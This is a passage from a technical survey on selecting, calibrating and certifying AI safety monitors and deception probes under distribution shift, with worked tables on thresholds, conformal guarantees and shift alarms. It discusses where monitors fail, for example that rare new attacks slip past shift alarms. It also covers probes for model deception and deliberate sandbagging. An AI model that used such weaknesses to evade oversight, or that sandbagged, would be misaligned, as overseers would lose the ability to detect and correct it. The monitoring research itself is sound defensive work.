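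$$\Lambda_\kappa = \{\lambda : L_{\text{avg}}(\lambda) \le (1+\kappa)\, \min_{\lambda'} L_{\text{avg}}(\lambda')\},$$

and then selects the member of $\Lambda_\kappa$ with the lowest worst loss. Zhang and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1%.

In the example with three probes, the best average error is 7%. A tolerance of 1% sets the limit at 7.07%, which only probe C meets. A tolerance of 15% raises the limit to 8.05%, which probe E also meets. Probe E is then selected because its worst error is 13%, compared with 20% for probe C. Probe D would meet the limit only with a tolerance of at least 43%.

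The method's guarantee assumes that one past period resembles the deployment period. Let $\lambda^*$ be the combination that is best in that past period. If $\lambda^*$ is within the tolerance, the selected combination's worst loss is no higher than the worst loss of $\lambda^*$. Apart from sampling error, the selected combination's loss in the period resembling deployment is therefore also no higher than the worst loss of $\lambda^*$. But a combination that is unusually good in one period may have a mediocre average, as probe D does. A tolerance of 1% would then exclude it, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

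Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models made of many decision trees. These models predicted the power a ship needs and the direction of electricity prices. They also tested the method's two parts separately. The ship figures are prediction errors and the electricity figures are 1 minus the AUROC, so lower is better for both.

| Validation sets | Selection rule | Ship, average | Ship, worst test set | Electricity, average | Electricity, worst test set |
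|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average | 1,476 | 2,404 | 0.178 | 0.227 |
| Random | Average, then worst | 1,443 | 2,241 | 0.183 | 0.229 |
| Ordered in time | Average | 1,169 | 1,669 | 0.169 | 0.211 |
| Ordered in time | Average, then worst | 1,109 | 1,397 | 0.165 | 0.211 |

Ordering the validation sets by time accounted for about 84% of the improvement in average loss on the ship data and 72% on the electricity data. The worst-case step added a clear benefit only on the ship data's worst test set. Using the worst case alone, or giving it priority over the average, performed worse than HyperTime. Tuning on random validation sets was worse than keeping the default settings on both tasks. The defaults had an average error of 1,240 on the ship data.

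On a third task of this kind, predicting city temperatures, HyperTime's lead over the best ordinary search was well within the variation between runs. With neural networks that predict a student's gender from a yearbook photograph, HyperTime reached 84.6% accuracy, against 83.9% for the best ordinary search and 77.7% without tuning, so ordinary search alone achieved most of the gain.

An operator could apply the time-ordering to a monitor with almost no extra work by grouping labelled attacks and harmless requests by month. This is an extrapolation, since none of the tests involved monitors. HyperTime's cross-validation trains the model on periods both before and after the one it is scored on. A deployed monitor never has data from the future, so training only on earlier periods would imitate deployment more closely.

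### Letting a language model judge what will transfer

All the rules so far use scores on labelled data. A rule can also use knowledge of what a feature means, which Yoo and Skapars (2026) obtained from a language model in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception in role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. The setting they selected was which directions in the activations a probe may use.

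The candidates for this set were principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. Yoo and Skapars kept the top 100 and selected among them in four steps:

1. For each component, find the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest.
2. Ask GPT-5-mini to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere, with low ratings for mere wording.
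3. Run the rating twice and keep the components that got the highest rating both times.
4. Train a probe on the role-play data using only those components.

A component that contrasted denial or deflection with giving details scored 6, while one that contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of project status scored 3.

The table shows AUROC on two of the three target datasets. In Insider Trading Report, a model acting as a trader decides whether to admit using inside information. In Sandbagging, a model deliberately underperforms on some tasks. The oracle search used target labels to choose components, then trained the probe on role-play data.

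| Components the probe could use | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Selected by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Selected by the oracle | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The judge closed 78% of the gap to the oracle on Insider Trading Report and 25% on Sandbagging. It made little difference on the third dataset, where the unrestricted probe already reached 0.874. Choosing components by their weights in a role-play probe was no better than using all the activations, which suggests that the probe relied most on features peculiar to role-play.

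The judge's selection contained the 19 components that received a 6, the highest rating given, in both runs. Target labels did not determine that number, but the cutoff depended on the ratings observed, and Yoo and Skapars report no results for other cutoffs. Target labels guided the oracle, as intended, and may also have influenced the choice of layer. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 because it had the highest AUROC across domains in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, and they don't say which datasets that ranking used.

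The 19 components that the judge selected did better than the 19 with the most variance and better than the 81 that the judge rejected. A comparison with random sets of 19 would have shown more directly how much the judge's ratings contributed. The evidence also comes from one model, one layer and a training set of only 231 examples.

### Synthetic validation data

An operator who knows what kinds of examples the labelled data lack can try to create them, for example by translating attacks, rewriting them in another format, adding known jailbreaks or padding them with extra text. Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by embedding short requests in public code, either at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Dang and colleagues do something similar for image monitors by adding generic threats to the data they use to tune the threshold.

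Synthetic data can represent only the changes somebody thought of, and transforming an example can change its correct label. For example, an attack rewritten as a story may no longer contain anything harmful. The operator has to check a sample of the rewritten cases by hand, because selecting on mislabelled examples would favour candidates that make the same mistakes.

A search can also favour probes that rely on artefacts of how the examples were made. Suppose one language model wrote all the harmful validation prompts and real users wrote all the harmless ones. A probe that recognises the language model's style makes no errors, so it scores better than one that recognises harm but has a 5% error rate. As with any spurious cue, a longer search is more likely to find such a probe.

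Kumar's deception probes are probably an example, since they may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. They had an AUROC above 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers in all four sizes of Gemma 3, so Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers from the search. In the smallest model, the selected layer was then layer 8 of 26, just past the cutoff. Excluding early layers probably does not remove the artefact, since later layers can carry the same information.

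Fomin's results suggest checking more generally whether a probe relies on recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. When many datasets contain only one class, a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset. Between 28% and 44% of a probe's most important features were shortcuts, meaning that their weights shrank sharply or changed sign when some dataset was left out. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify datasets all failed to close the gap between cross-validation and held-out performance.

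Such artefacts are easier to prevent when making the data. The same generator can write both harmful and harmless examples, so that its style doesn't predict the label. An operator with several generators can also treat each as a domain and leave out one at a time.

The transformations used for validation have to be kept out of training too. *PEER pressure* (2025), a study of image classifiers, describes validation sets made by altering source images. If the candidates also train on images altered in the same way, their scores on such a set measure how well they learned those alterations and are little help in predicting how they would handle a change that nobody simulated.

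## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping an error guarantee

A candidate that transfers well can still fail in deployment if its alarm threshold is too high or too low. The usual method is to score harmless source examples and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 1%, score above it. The false positive rate stays at 1% only if harmless requests get similar scores in deployment.

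### How a 1% false positive rate drifts

Suppose a monitor's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if a shift adds the same amount to every score and the operator keeps the threshold.

| Change in every score | AUROC | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught |
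|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| −0.5 | 0.983 | 0.24% | 57% |
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| +0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% |
| +1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |

Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC, but if the threshold stays fixed, adding 0.5 raises false alarms from 10,000 to 34,000 per million harmless requests. Subtracting 0.5 is harder to notice because the operator sees fewer false alarms, which looks like an improvement, while the share of missed attacks rises from 25% to 43%. Shire and Kim saw shifts in both directions when they kept old thresholds after model updates.

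### Which data to tune the threshold on

With labelled examples of both classes, an operator can search for the best threshold. The search sorts the examples' scores, tries a threshold between each pair of adjacent scores and keeps the one that does best on a chosen measure. This takes almost no computation, and the result depends on the measure and the data.

Dang and colleagues compared four choices of data for 24 monitors of image classifiers. The monitors applied each of the four scoring methods described earlier to six networks, two for each of three image collections. An alarm counted as correct if the network had misclassified the image. The nine threats were three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three distortions (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause an error.

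Each threat took a turn as the target. The researchers tuned the threshold on one of these sets, then tested it on other in-distribution images (images like the training data) and other examples of the target threat:

- in-distribution images only
- in-distribution images and the target threat
- in-distribution images and the other eight threats
- in-distribution images and all nine threats

They tuned for two measures. Recall is the share of errors caught, and specificity is the share of correct predictions accepted:

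$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}} .$$

At first, choosing the threshold by F1 made it so low in 116 of 864 experiments that the monitor rejected every test image. This can happen when most of the tuning examples are errors. If 90% are errors, rejecting everything gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95, but a g-mean of zero. The researchers therefore repeated examples of the rarer class before computing F1.

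Tuning on in-distribution images and the target threat worked best on both measures. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse. With those eight included, adding the target threat made no detectable difference, because its examples were a small part of the tuning data.

When the target threat was unavailable for tuning, using the other eight threats helped if the researchers tuned for F1 and hurt if they tuned for g-mean. They then compared the better version of each approach. In-distribution images tuned for g-mean gave a higher g-mean on the test data than the eight threats tuned for F1 ($p = 3 \times 10^{-10}$), with no detectable difference in F1 ($p = 0.2$). The higher g-mean is partly expected, since only the in-distribution approach was tuned for it. The F1 result is more informative, because the eight threats were tuned for F1 and still did not do detectably better. The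 researchers recommend in-distribution data and g-mean for an operator who can't anticipate the threat.

The researchers attribute the result to the wide range of scores that eight different threats produce. Some distorted images look very unusual but are still classified correctly by the network, while some attacks cause errors without making the image look unusual. Tuning for F1 lowers the threshold to catch the second group, and tuning for g-mean raises it to accept the first. Either threshold can then be wrong for the single threat in the test. Their only evidence for this is one example, which they chose because it fitted their overall results and showed large differences, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't test it.

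A common rule sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. Tuning for g-mean gave better F1 and g-mean scores than this rule on all four kinds of data, but the rule produced fewer false alarms.

The advice about g-mean probably doesn't extend to monitors for rare harms, because g-mean weights the two error rates equally. Of the two monitors compared earlier with unequal weights on the errors, g-mean ranks the one that catches more attacks higher (0.95 against 0.84). But when harm is very rare, the other, stricter monitor is better unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm. An operator could use in-distribution data with a measure that accounts for how bad each error is, but Dang and colleagues did not test one.

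### Automatic tuning with Monitizer

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that automates this kind of tuning for image classifiers. Its monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. The user supplies a network and a dataset, and can choose among 19 monitors. The tool then looks for good hyperparameters, including the threshold, using random search, grid search or gradient descent.

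The user also specifies an objective, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. That limit allows a false positive rate of up to 30%, which is far too high for most safety monitors. The tool can create noisy, blurred, rotated or colour-inverted images from the user's own data, and it validates on examples that are not in the final test. If there are several objectives, it tries different weightings and reports the trade-offs.

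Dang and colleagues would call this tuning with knowledge of the target threat. The search finds settings for the shifts that the user names, and those settings may not suit other shifts. Among the monitors compared on a network that recognises handwritten digits, GradNorm had the highest AUROC for detecting random noise and the lowest for detecting inverted colours. Automating the search therefore leaves the hardest decision, which shifts to expect, to the operator.

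### What exchangeability guarantees

None of these tuning methods limits the error rate in deployment. Conformal calibration does, under one assumption. Suppose an operator has $n$ harmless examples that played no part in training or choosing the monitor, and will accept a false positive rate of $\alpha$. The method sorts their scores and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold:

$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

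With 999 examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

The assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the $n$ old scores and the score of a new harmless request have the same joint distribution in whatever order one lists them. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, and only the top ten ranks put it above the threshold. In general,

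$$P(s_{\text{new}} > \tau) \le \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

This bound holds for any monitor, any distribution of scores and any sample size. But if $\alpha = 1\%$ and there are fewer than 99 examples, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor meets the bound by never raising an alarm.

The guarantee does not limit missed attacks, so a monitor that assigns scores at random can meet it. An operator can limit misses by applying the same method to harmful examples. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration examples, the false positive rate of any one threshold typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. The rate is also an average over all harmless requests, so the monitor may flag far more than 1% of some particular kind.

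After a shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank. If every score rises by 1, as in the first table, the chance of a false alarm is 9.2% instead of 1%. A larger source sample doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise.

What matters is the change in scores, which can be small even when the inputs change a lot. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, extend an earlier bound that makes this precise. For ordinary conformal calibration, it becomes

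$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le \tau) \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TV}(\mathbf S^i, \mathbf S).$$

Here $\mathbf S$ is the list of all $n+1$ scores, and $\mathbf S^i$ is the same list with the new score and the $i$-th score swapped. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under exchangeability, swapping doesn't change the list's distribution, so the sum is zero. If users switch from recipes to tax questions but harmless requests keep the same distribution of scores, the guarantee still holds.

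Measuring this change normally requires labelled deployment data. As long as harm stays rare, the operator can instead set the threshold to flag 1% of recent unlabelled traffic, as in one of Shire and Kim's repairs. However, this leaves the miss rate unknown.

### Weighted thresholds

Importance weights can restore the guarantee after a covariate shift, if the operator knows them exactly. Let $r_i$ be the weight of calibration example $i$, and $r_x$ the weight of the new input. Weighted conformal prediction takes the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a distribution that gives each score $s_i$ the probability

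$$\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j + r_x}$$

and gives the remaining probability, $r_x / (\sum_j r_j + r_x)$, to infinity. The part at infinity represents the new input, whose score could be anything. If it is larger than $\alpha$, the threshold is infinite.

Take the earlier example in which long prompts have a weight of 10, and suppose harmless prompts have the same mix of lengths. With 1,000 harmless calibration prompts, the weights add up to about 1,000. For a new long prompt, the probability at infinity is then $10/1{,}010$, just under 1%, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is the highest calibration score. With 500 calibration prompts, that probability is about 2%, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor can't flag any long prompt.

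Lin and colleagues avoid these extremes by replacing $r_x$ with a regularisation parameter $\lambda$ that is the same for every new input. They developed the method for language models that answer multiple-choice questions, not for safety monitors. For each question, the method returns a set of possible answers, and the error rate is the share of questions whose set omits the correct answer. They estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes source from target questions by their embeddings, which are lists of 384 numbers that represent each question's meaning.

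The method sets $\lambda$ to the largest weight in the calibration set rather than tuning it on target data, because its bound requires a value at least that high. When all the weights are 1, this choice also reduces the method to ordinary conformal prediction. In a comparison of six multiples of this value, from 0 to 5, the value itself balanced coverage against the size of the answer sets. With this fixed rule, the operator doesn't have to select $\lambda$ under a shift. The rule doesn't restore the full guarantee, because the bound still subtracts a term for the change in scores, which can't be measured without target labels.

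The experiments covered 16 language models and 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 pairs per model. The target coverage was 90%, meaning the answer sets should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of this target on some pairs for every model, and its median coverage was below 90% for several models. The weighted method raised median coverage for every model and reduced the shortfalls, but produced somewhat larger sets.

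A 1% false positive rate would be more demanding than the paper's 10% error rate. With the paper's choice of $\lambda$, the probability placed at infinity can be as high as $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. At the 1% rate, a finite threshold is therefore guaranteed only when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is at least 9,801, compared with 99 examples when the weights are equal.

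Estimating the weights can also fail outright. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested four safety classifiers. For three of them, the classifier used to estimate the weights separated source from target perfectly, and every weight fell to the lowest value allowed. All calibration examples then counted equally, so the weighting had no effect, and no error message appeared. This is direct evidence from safety monitors of a problem that was earlier only inferred from the formula. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage after a shift over time by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure whether compression helped with other shifts.

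### Learn-then-test

Conformal calibration takes the monitor as given. If an operator calibrates many monitors and keeps the one that looks best on the same data, its low error may be luck. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe a method called learn-then-test, whose guarantee includes the selection. It has five steps:

1. Fix a list of candidates without using the calibration data. They can be different monitors, different thresholds for one monitor, or both.
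2. For each candidate $h_k$, state the hypothesis that its true error $R(h_k)$ is above the limit $\alpha$.
3. Compute a p-value, which is small if the calibration results would be surprisingly good for a candidate with an error above the limit.
4. Reject the hypotheses with small enough p-values, correcting for the number of tests. The corresponding candidates are now certified.
5. Deploy any certified candidate, such as the one that catches the most attacks.

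The guarantee for the chosen candidate $\hat h$ is

$$P\big(R(\hat h) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of certifying any candidate that exceeds the limit. If no candidate passes, the method certifies nothing.

Without a correction for multiple testing, a long search would make a false certificate likely. Farzaneh and Simeone calculate that 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false claim, have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of $K$ candidates at level $\delta/K$.

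With this correction, the data required grow much more slowly than the number of candidates. To certify one candidate at a false positive rate of 1% with 95% confidence, an operator needs 299 harmless examples with no false alarm, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. With the 1,440 probe settings in the earlier grid, a candidate needs 1,022 such examples, about 3.4 times as many. A few false alarms would raise both figures.

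Certifying a miss rate of at most 10% requires harmful examples, which are harder to collect. If there is only one candidate, it needs 29 of these examples with no misses, but if there are 1,440 candidates, each needs 98 with no misses. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe tests for several requirements at once, so an operator could limit both false alarms and misses.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples are drawn independently from the deployment distribution. If they come from the source distribution instead, the method only guarantees that the chosen monitor meets the limit on the source. A smaller $\delta$ makes that guarantee more reliable but doesn't extend it to deployment.

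### When source data certify too little or too much

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested similar certificates under several shifts. They used language models that answer a multiple-choice question only if they are confident enough, so extending the results to safety monitors is an inference. The threshold for answering had to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, with 95% confidence.

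One test used MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of questions from many subjects, for calibration and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, for deployment. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, calibration on MMLU-Pro certified no threshold that allowed any answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the science questions, compared with 69.5% when calibrated on science questions. Calibrating on MMLU-Pro was too cautious here, so it made the models less useful but not less safe.

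Labelled science questions solved the problem for Llama, but 25 were too few for the method to certify anything. By the arithmetic above, a model with a 10% error rate has a 7% chance of making no errors in 25 questions, which is more than the 5% allowed. With 50 labelled questions, the model answered 27.7% of the questions, and with 500 it answered 70.4%.

Another shift, changing Qwen's prompt to ask for explicit reasoning, raised the error rate at the old threshold to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating the threshold on the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

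A change in the mix of questions could also push the error above the limit. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. With a single threshold, the error exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it never did for these two models. The 47% overstates the effect of the shift, since the single threshold failed in 11% of Qwen trials even without one. The researchers attribute the failures without a shift to the small calibration sample. Two other plausible causes are that they tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried, and that they measured the error on finite test sets.

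Separate thresholds for different groups of prompts would be easy to use in a monitor when the operator can tell which group a prompt belongs to. Suppose a single threshold flags 0.8% of short harmless prompts and 5% of long ones. The overall false positive rate is about 1% if 5% of harmless prompts are long, but it rises to 2.9% if half are long. Separate thresholds that each flag 1% of the harmless prompts in their group keep the overall rate at 1% for any mix of lengths, so the operator doesn't need to know the new mix in advance. The operator does need enough harmless examples of each length, and the kinds of harmless prompts within each group must stay the same.

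### A guarantee that does not cover the selection

The way a monitor's settings were chosen can invalidate its guarantee, even when the data hasn't shifted. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with CALD, a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. CALD raises an alarm when a batch of unlabelled data has shifted in a way that may make the model fail.

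For each new batch, CALD briefly fine-tunes part of the model with two aims: to stay correct on a small labelled set, and to contradict its own original predictions on the new batch. On familiar data, these aims conflict, so the loss on the labelled set stays high. On strongly shifted data, they conflict less and the loss falls further. CALD first repeats the procedure on $K$ batches known to be unshifted, then raises an alarm if a new batch gives a loss in the lowest $\alpha$ share of those results. By exchangeability, the chance of a false alarm on an unshifted batch is at most

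$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and the 50 calibration batches in the main tests, the bound is about 7%.

The proof requires the hyperparameters to be fixed in advance, but in the main tests Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each dataset and model, using data that they knew had shifted. They state that the guarantee does not cover this procedure. With one fixed learning rate, average detection was similar, and the observed false-alarm rates stayed close to the bound. Even so, an operator can't assume that a published detection rate and a published guarantee apply to the same configuration.

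The bound also does not cover alarms about shifts that do little harm. Nguyen and colleagues counted a shift as benign if it lowered accuracy by no more than 4.8 percentage points. CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time on bank-marketing data with such a shift. On four of the seven benign datasets, it did so at most 8% of the time, taking the better of its two versions for each.

### Detecting a shift during deployment

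An operator who can't predict a shift can watch for one and recalibrate when it appears. Leong tested an alarm that compares the scores in a sliding window of recent requests with a fixed reference sample. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \sup_s \big|\hat F_{\text{window}}(s) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big|,$$

where $\hat F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. The alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds a limit.

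That limit has to allow for repeated testing. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a monitor that runs for long enough will almost certainly raise one. Leong therefore simulated 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest $D$ in each and used the 97th percentile of these values as the limit. This controls false alarms only over streams about as long as the simulated ones.

Across 800 combinations of classifier, shift, window size and random seed, the alarm detected 86.8% of shifts without also going off on a matching stream that had no shift. With a window of 100 requests, it reacted after about 40 requests on average. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the test simulated a much larger change than most operators would face. Leong points out that the test measured how well the alarm detected changed scores, not lost accuracy.

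A new attack would probably not trigger such an alarm. A change that affects only 10 requests in a million can shift the underlying distribution of scores by at most 0.001 percentage points at any value, far less than the noise in a window of 100.

Even a change in harmless scores can be hard to detect this way. In the first table, adding 0.5 to every score more than triples the false positive rate, but the expected difference between the two distributions is only about 0.20. A single comparison of two samples of 100 needs a difference of about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, and repeated comparisons need a larger one. Counting the monitor's alarms would check this more directly. Among 1,000 requests, the expected number would rise from 10, give or take about 3, to 34.

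The limit on $D$ also depends on the traffic used to set it. Leong found that false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent when the stream contained the varied requests of ordinary production traffic, unless the limit was recalibrated on representative traffic. An operator therefore needs a sample of real traffic to set the shift alarm as well as the monitor's own threshold.

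## Labelling a few deployment examples, or not selecting at all

With labelled deployment data, an operator could measure most of what they have to guess when using the methods described so far, but reviewers can label only a tiny share of a monitor's traffic. The operator can get more from a few labels by choosing carefully which requests to label. They can also rely less on any selection criterion by combining the candidates or by using a monitor whose performance barely depends on its settings.

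### Labelling the requests on which two monitors disagree

Suppose an operator has narrowed the choice to two monitors, F and G, and runs both on 100,000 deployment requests. They disagree on 200. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only the 200 disputed requests can make their error totals differ. Labelling those 200 is therefore enough to show which monitor makes fewer errors on the 100,000. A random sample of 200 requests would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any disputed request.

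Say the reviewers find this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only F raises an alarm | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Only G raises an alarm | 4 | 46 | 50 |

On the disputed requests, F makes 148 errors (144 false alarms and 4 misses) and G makes 52 (46 false alarms and 6 misses). F catches two more harmful requests but raises 98 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

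These labels don't show how many harmful requests both monitors miss. Suppose both catch another 40 harmful requests. If they share no misses, F misses 4 of 50 (8%) and G misses 6 (12%). If both also miss another 50, F misses 54% and G misses 56%. F misses two fewer requests than G in either case, but with 50 shared misses neither monitor is good enough to rely on.

The result for this sample may not hold for future traffic either. Ten flips of a fair coin split 6 to 4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time, so the labels hardly show which monitor will catch more harm. The difference in false alarms, however, is much too large to be luck.

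If there are too many disputed requests to label, labelling a random sample is enough. Probes A and B from the earlier example have target errors of 21% and 6%, so they disagree on 15% to 27% of prompts, and B is right on at least 78% of those. Labelling 100 randomly chosen disputed prompts would almost certainly show which probe is better. With hundreds of candidates, however, at least one disagrees with the rest on many requests, so the operator needs a rule for which ones to label first.

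### Choosing among many candidates

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* proposes such a rule, called CODA. Before anyone labels anything, CODA adds up the probabilities that all the candidates give to each class and takes the class with the highest total as a provisional label. Comparing each candidate with these labels gives a first estimate of its error rates for each class. CODA then repeats three steps:

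1. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
2. Ask a person to label the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
3. Update every candidate's estimated error rates with the answer.

The expected reduction from labelling example $x$ is

$$H(P) - \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\, H(P^{c}),$$

where $P$ is the list of probabilities from the first step and $H$ is its entropy. The estimated probability that $x$ belongs to class $c$ is $\pi(c \mid x)$, and $P^c$ is what $P$ would become if the reviewer answered $c$.

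The researchers tested CODA on 26 image and text tasks with more than 3,500 models. In over half of cases, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and in over 80% it needed fewer than 100. On 18 tasks, it had the lowest total regret of six methods over the first 100 labels. It did worse than labelling at random on four tasks.

The table gives the average regret, apparently in percentage points, over the first 100 labels for four tasks. It also includes results for a simpler rule that always labels the example on which the candidates disagree most.

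| Task | Random labels | Most disputed examples | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 22.3 |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Animals in wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

CODA did badly on CivilComments, the task closest to safety monitoring. The researchers attribute this failure, and the one on CoLA, to unbalanced classes combined with candidate models that favour one class. CODA initially assumes that the classes are more balanced than they are. On CoLA, after about 70 labels, it selected a model that gives every sentence the same label. Imbalance alone does not explain the failures, because CODA did well on iWildCam, which is also unbalanced. Still, harmful requests can be far rarer than the smaller class in either CivilComments or CoLA.

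CODA also looks for the most accurate candidate, which may not be the one an operator wants. On CivilComments, the most accurate model correctly classified 98% of the comments in the larger class but 54% of those in the smaller one, and a monitor like that would miss nearly half of the harmful cases.

Labelling the most disputed examples beat random labelling on only 12 of the 26 tasks. One likely reason is that this rule calculates error rates from the disputed examples as if they were typical. The comparison of F and G avoids this problem because it covers every dispute and measures only a difference.

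### Correcting for uneven sampling

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, show how to estimate one model's error from examples chosen unevenly. Their method draws each example at random, but with a higher probability $q$ where the model is more likely to be wrong. It then weights the errors to undo the uneven choice. With $N$ examples and $M$ labels, the weight of the $m$-th label is

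$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

If all the remaining examples are equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. When $M$ is small compared with $N$, an example that was half as likely to be picked as under random labelling counts about double. The weighted average is unbiased, and it is more precise than the average from random labelling if $q$ is roughly proportional to the model's actual loss on each example.

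Estimating where the model is wrong requires a second model, called a surrogate. If the model serves as its own surrogate instead, most labels go to examples where it is unsure, so they rarely reveal its confident mistakes. For a standard network trained on a small set of clothing images, this gave less precise estimates than random labelling. A random forest, which is a different type of model, was the best surrogate in that test, although it was not a stronger classifier. In larger tests with an ensemble of networks as the surrogate, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter of the usual number of labels on two simpler image collections and about half on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

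They also gave every example a minimum probability of selection, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The correction can still be very noisy when harms are rare. Suppose a monitor passes 100,000 requests, of which 25 are harmful. A stronger language model picks out 1,000 suspicious ones, including 20 of the 25. Reviewers label all 1,000, plus a random 1,000 of the other 99,000.

An estimate based on the suspicious requests alone would put the harmful share of passed requests at 2%, which is 80 times the true share. Correcting for this means counting each harmful request in the random sample as 99. The corrected estimate of the number of missed harms is right on average, but about 95% of the time the random sample contains none of the remaining five harmful requests, and the estimate is 20. Otherwise it is at least 119. In practice, the search mostly finds attacks that the stronger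 model can recognise.

The operator can't set a conformal threshold from labels chosen this way without further correction, because the labelled requests are not exchangeable with ordinary traffic.

### Averaging the candidates

An operator can also deploy an average of the candidates' scores instead of picking one candidate. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be their scores for a request, $\bar f$ the average, and $y$ the correct label (1 for harmful and 0 for harmless). Then

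$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac1k\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac1k\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the candidates' average squared error, and the second is the spread of their scores. Averaging the scores therefore never gives a higher squared error than picking a candidate at random would on average, although the best candidate can still do better. Averaging helps most when the candidates disagree.

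Majority votes have the same limitation. If three monitors each independently miss 20% of attacks, their majority vote misses 10.4%. If all three miss the same attacks, the vote still misses 20%.

Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, calculate how much each candidate should count. Their combined score is $\sum_i c_i f_i$, and the coefficients are $c = G^{-1} g$, where

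$$G_{ij} = \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m f_i(x'_k)\,f_j(x'_k), \qquad g_i = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n w(x_k)\,y_k\,f_i(x_k).$$

The matrix $G$ measures how similar the candidates' scores are on $m$ unlabelled deployment examples $x'_k$. The vector $g$ measures how well each candidate's scores match the labels of $n$ source examples, using importance weights $w$.

Let $R$ be the squared error on the target, $\hat f$ the calculated combination, $f^*$ the best possible combination of the same candidates, and $f_q$ the best possible predictor of any kind. With probability $1-\delta$, and with enough data,

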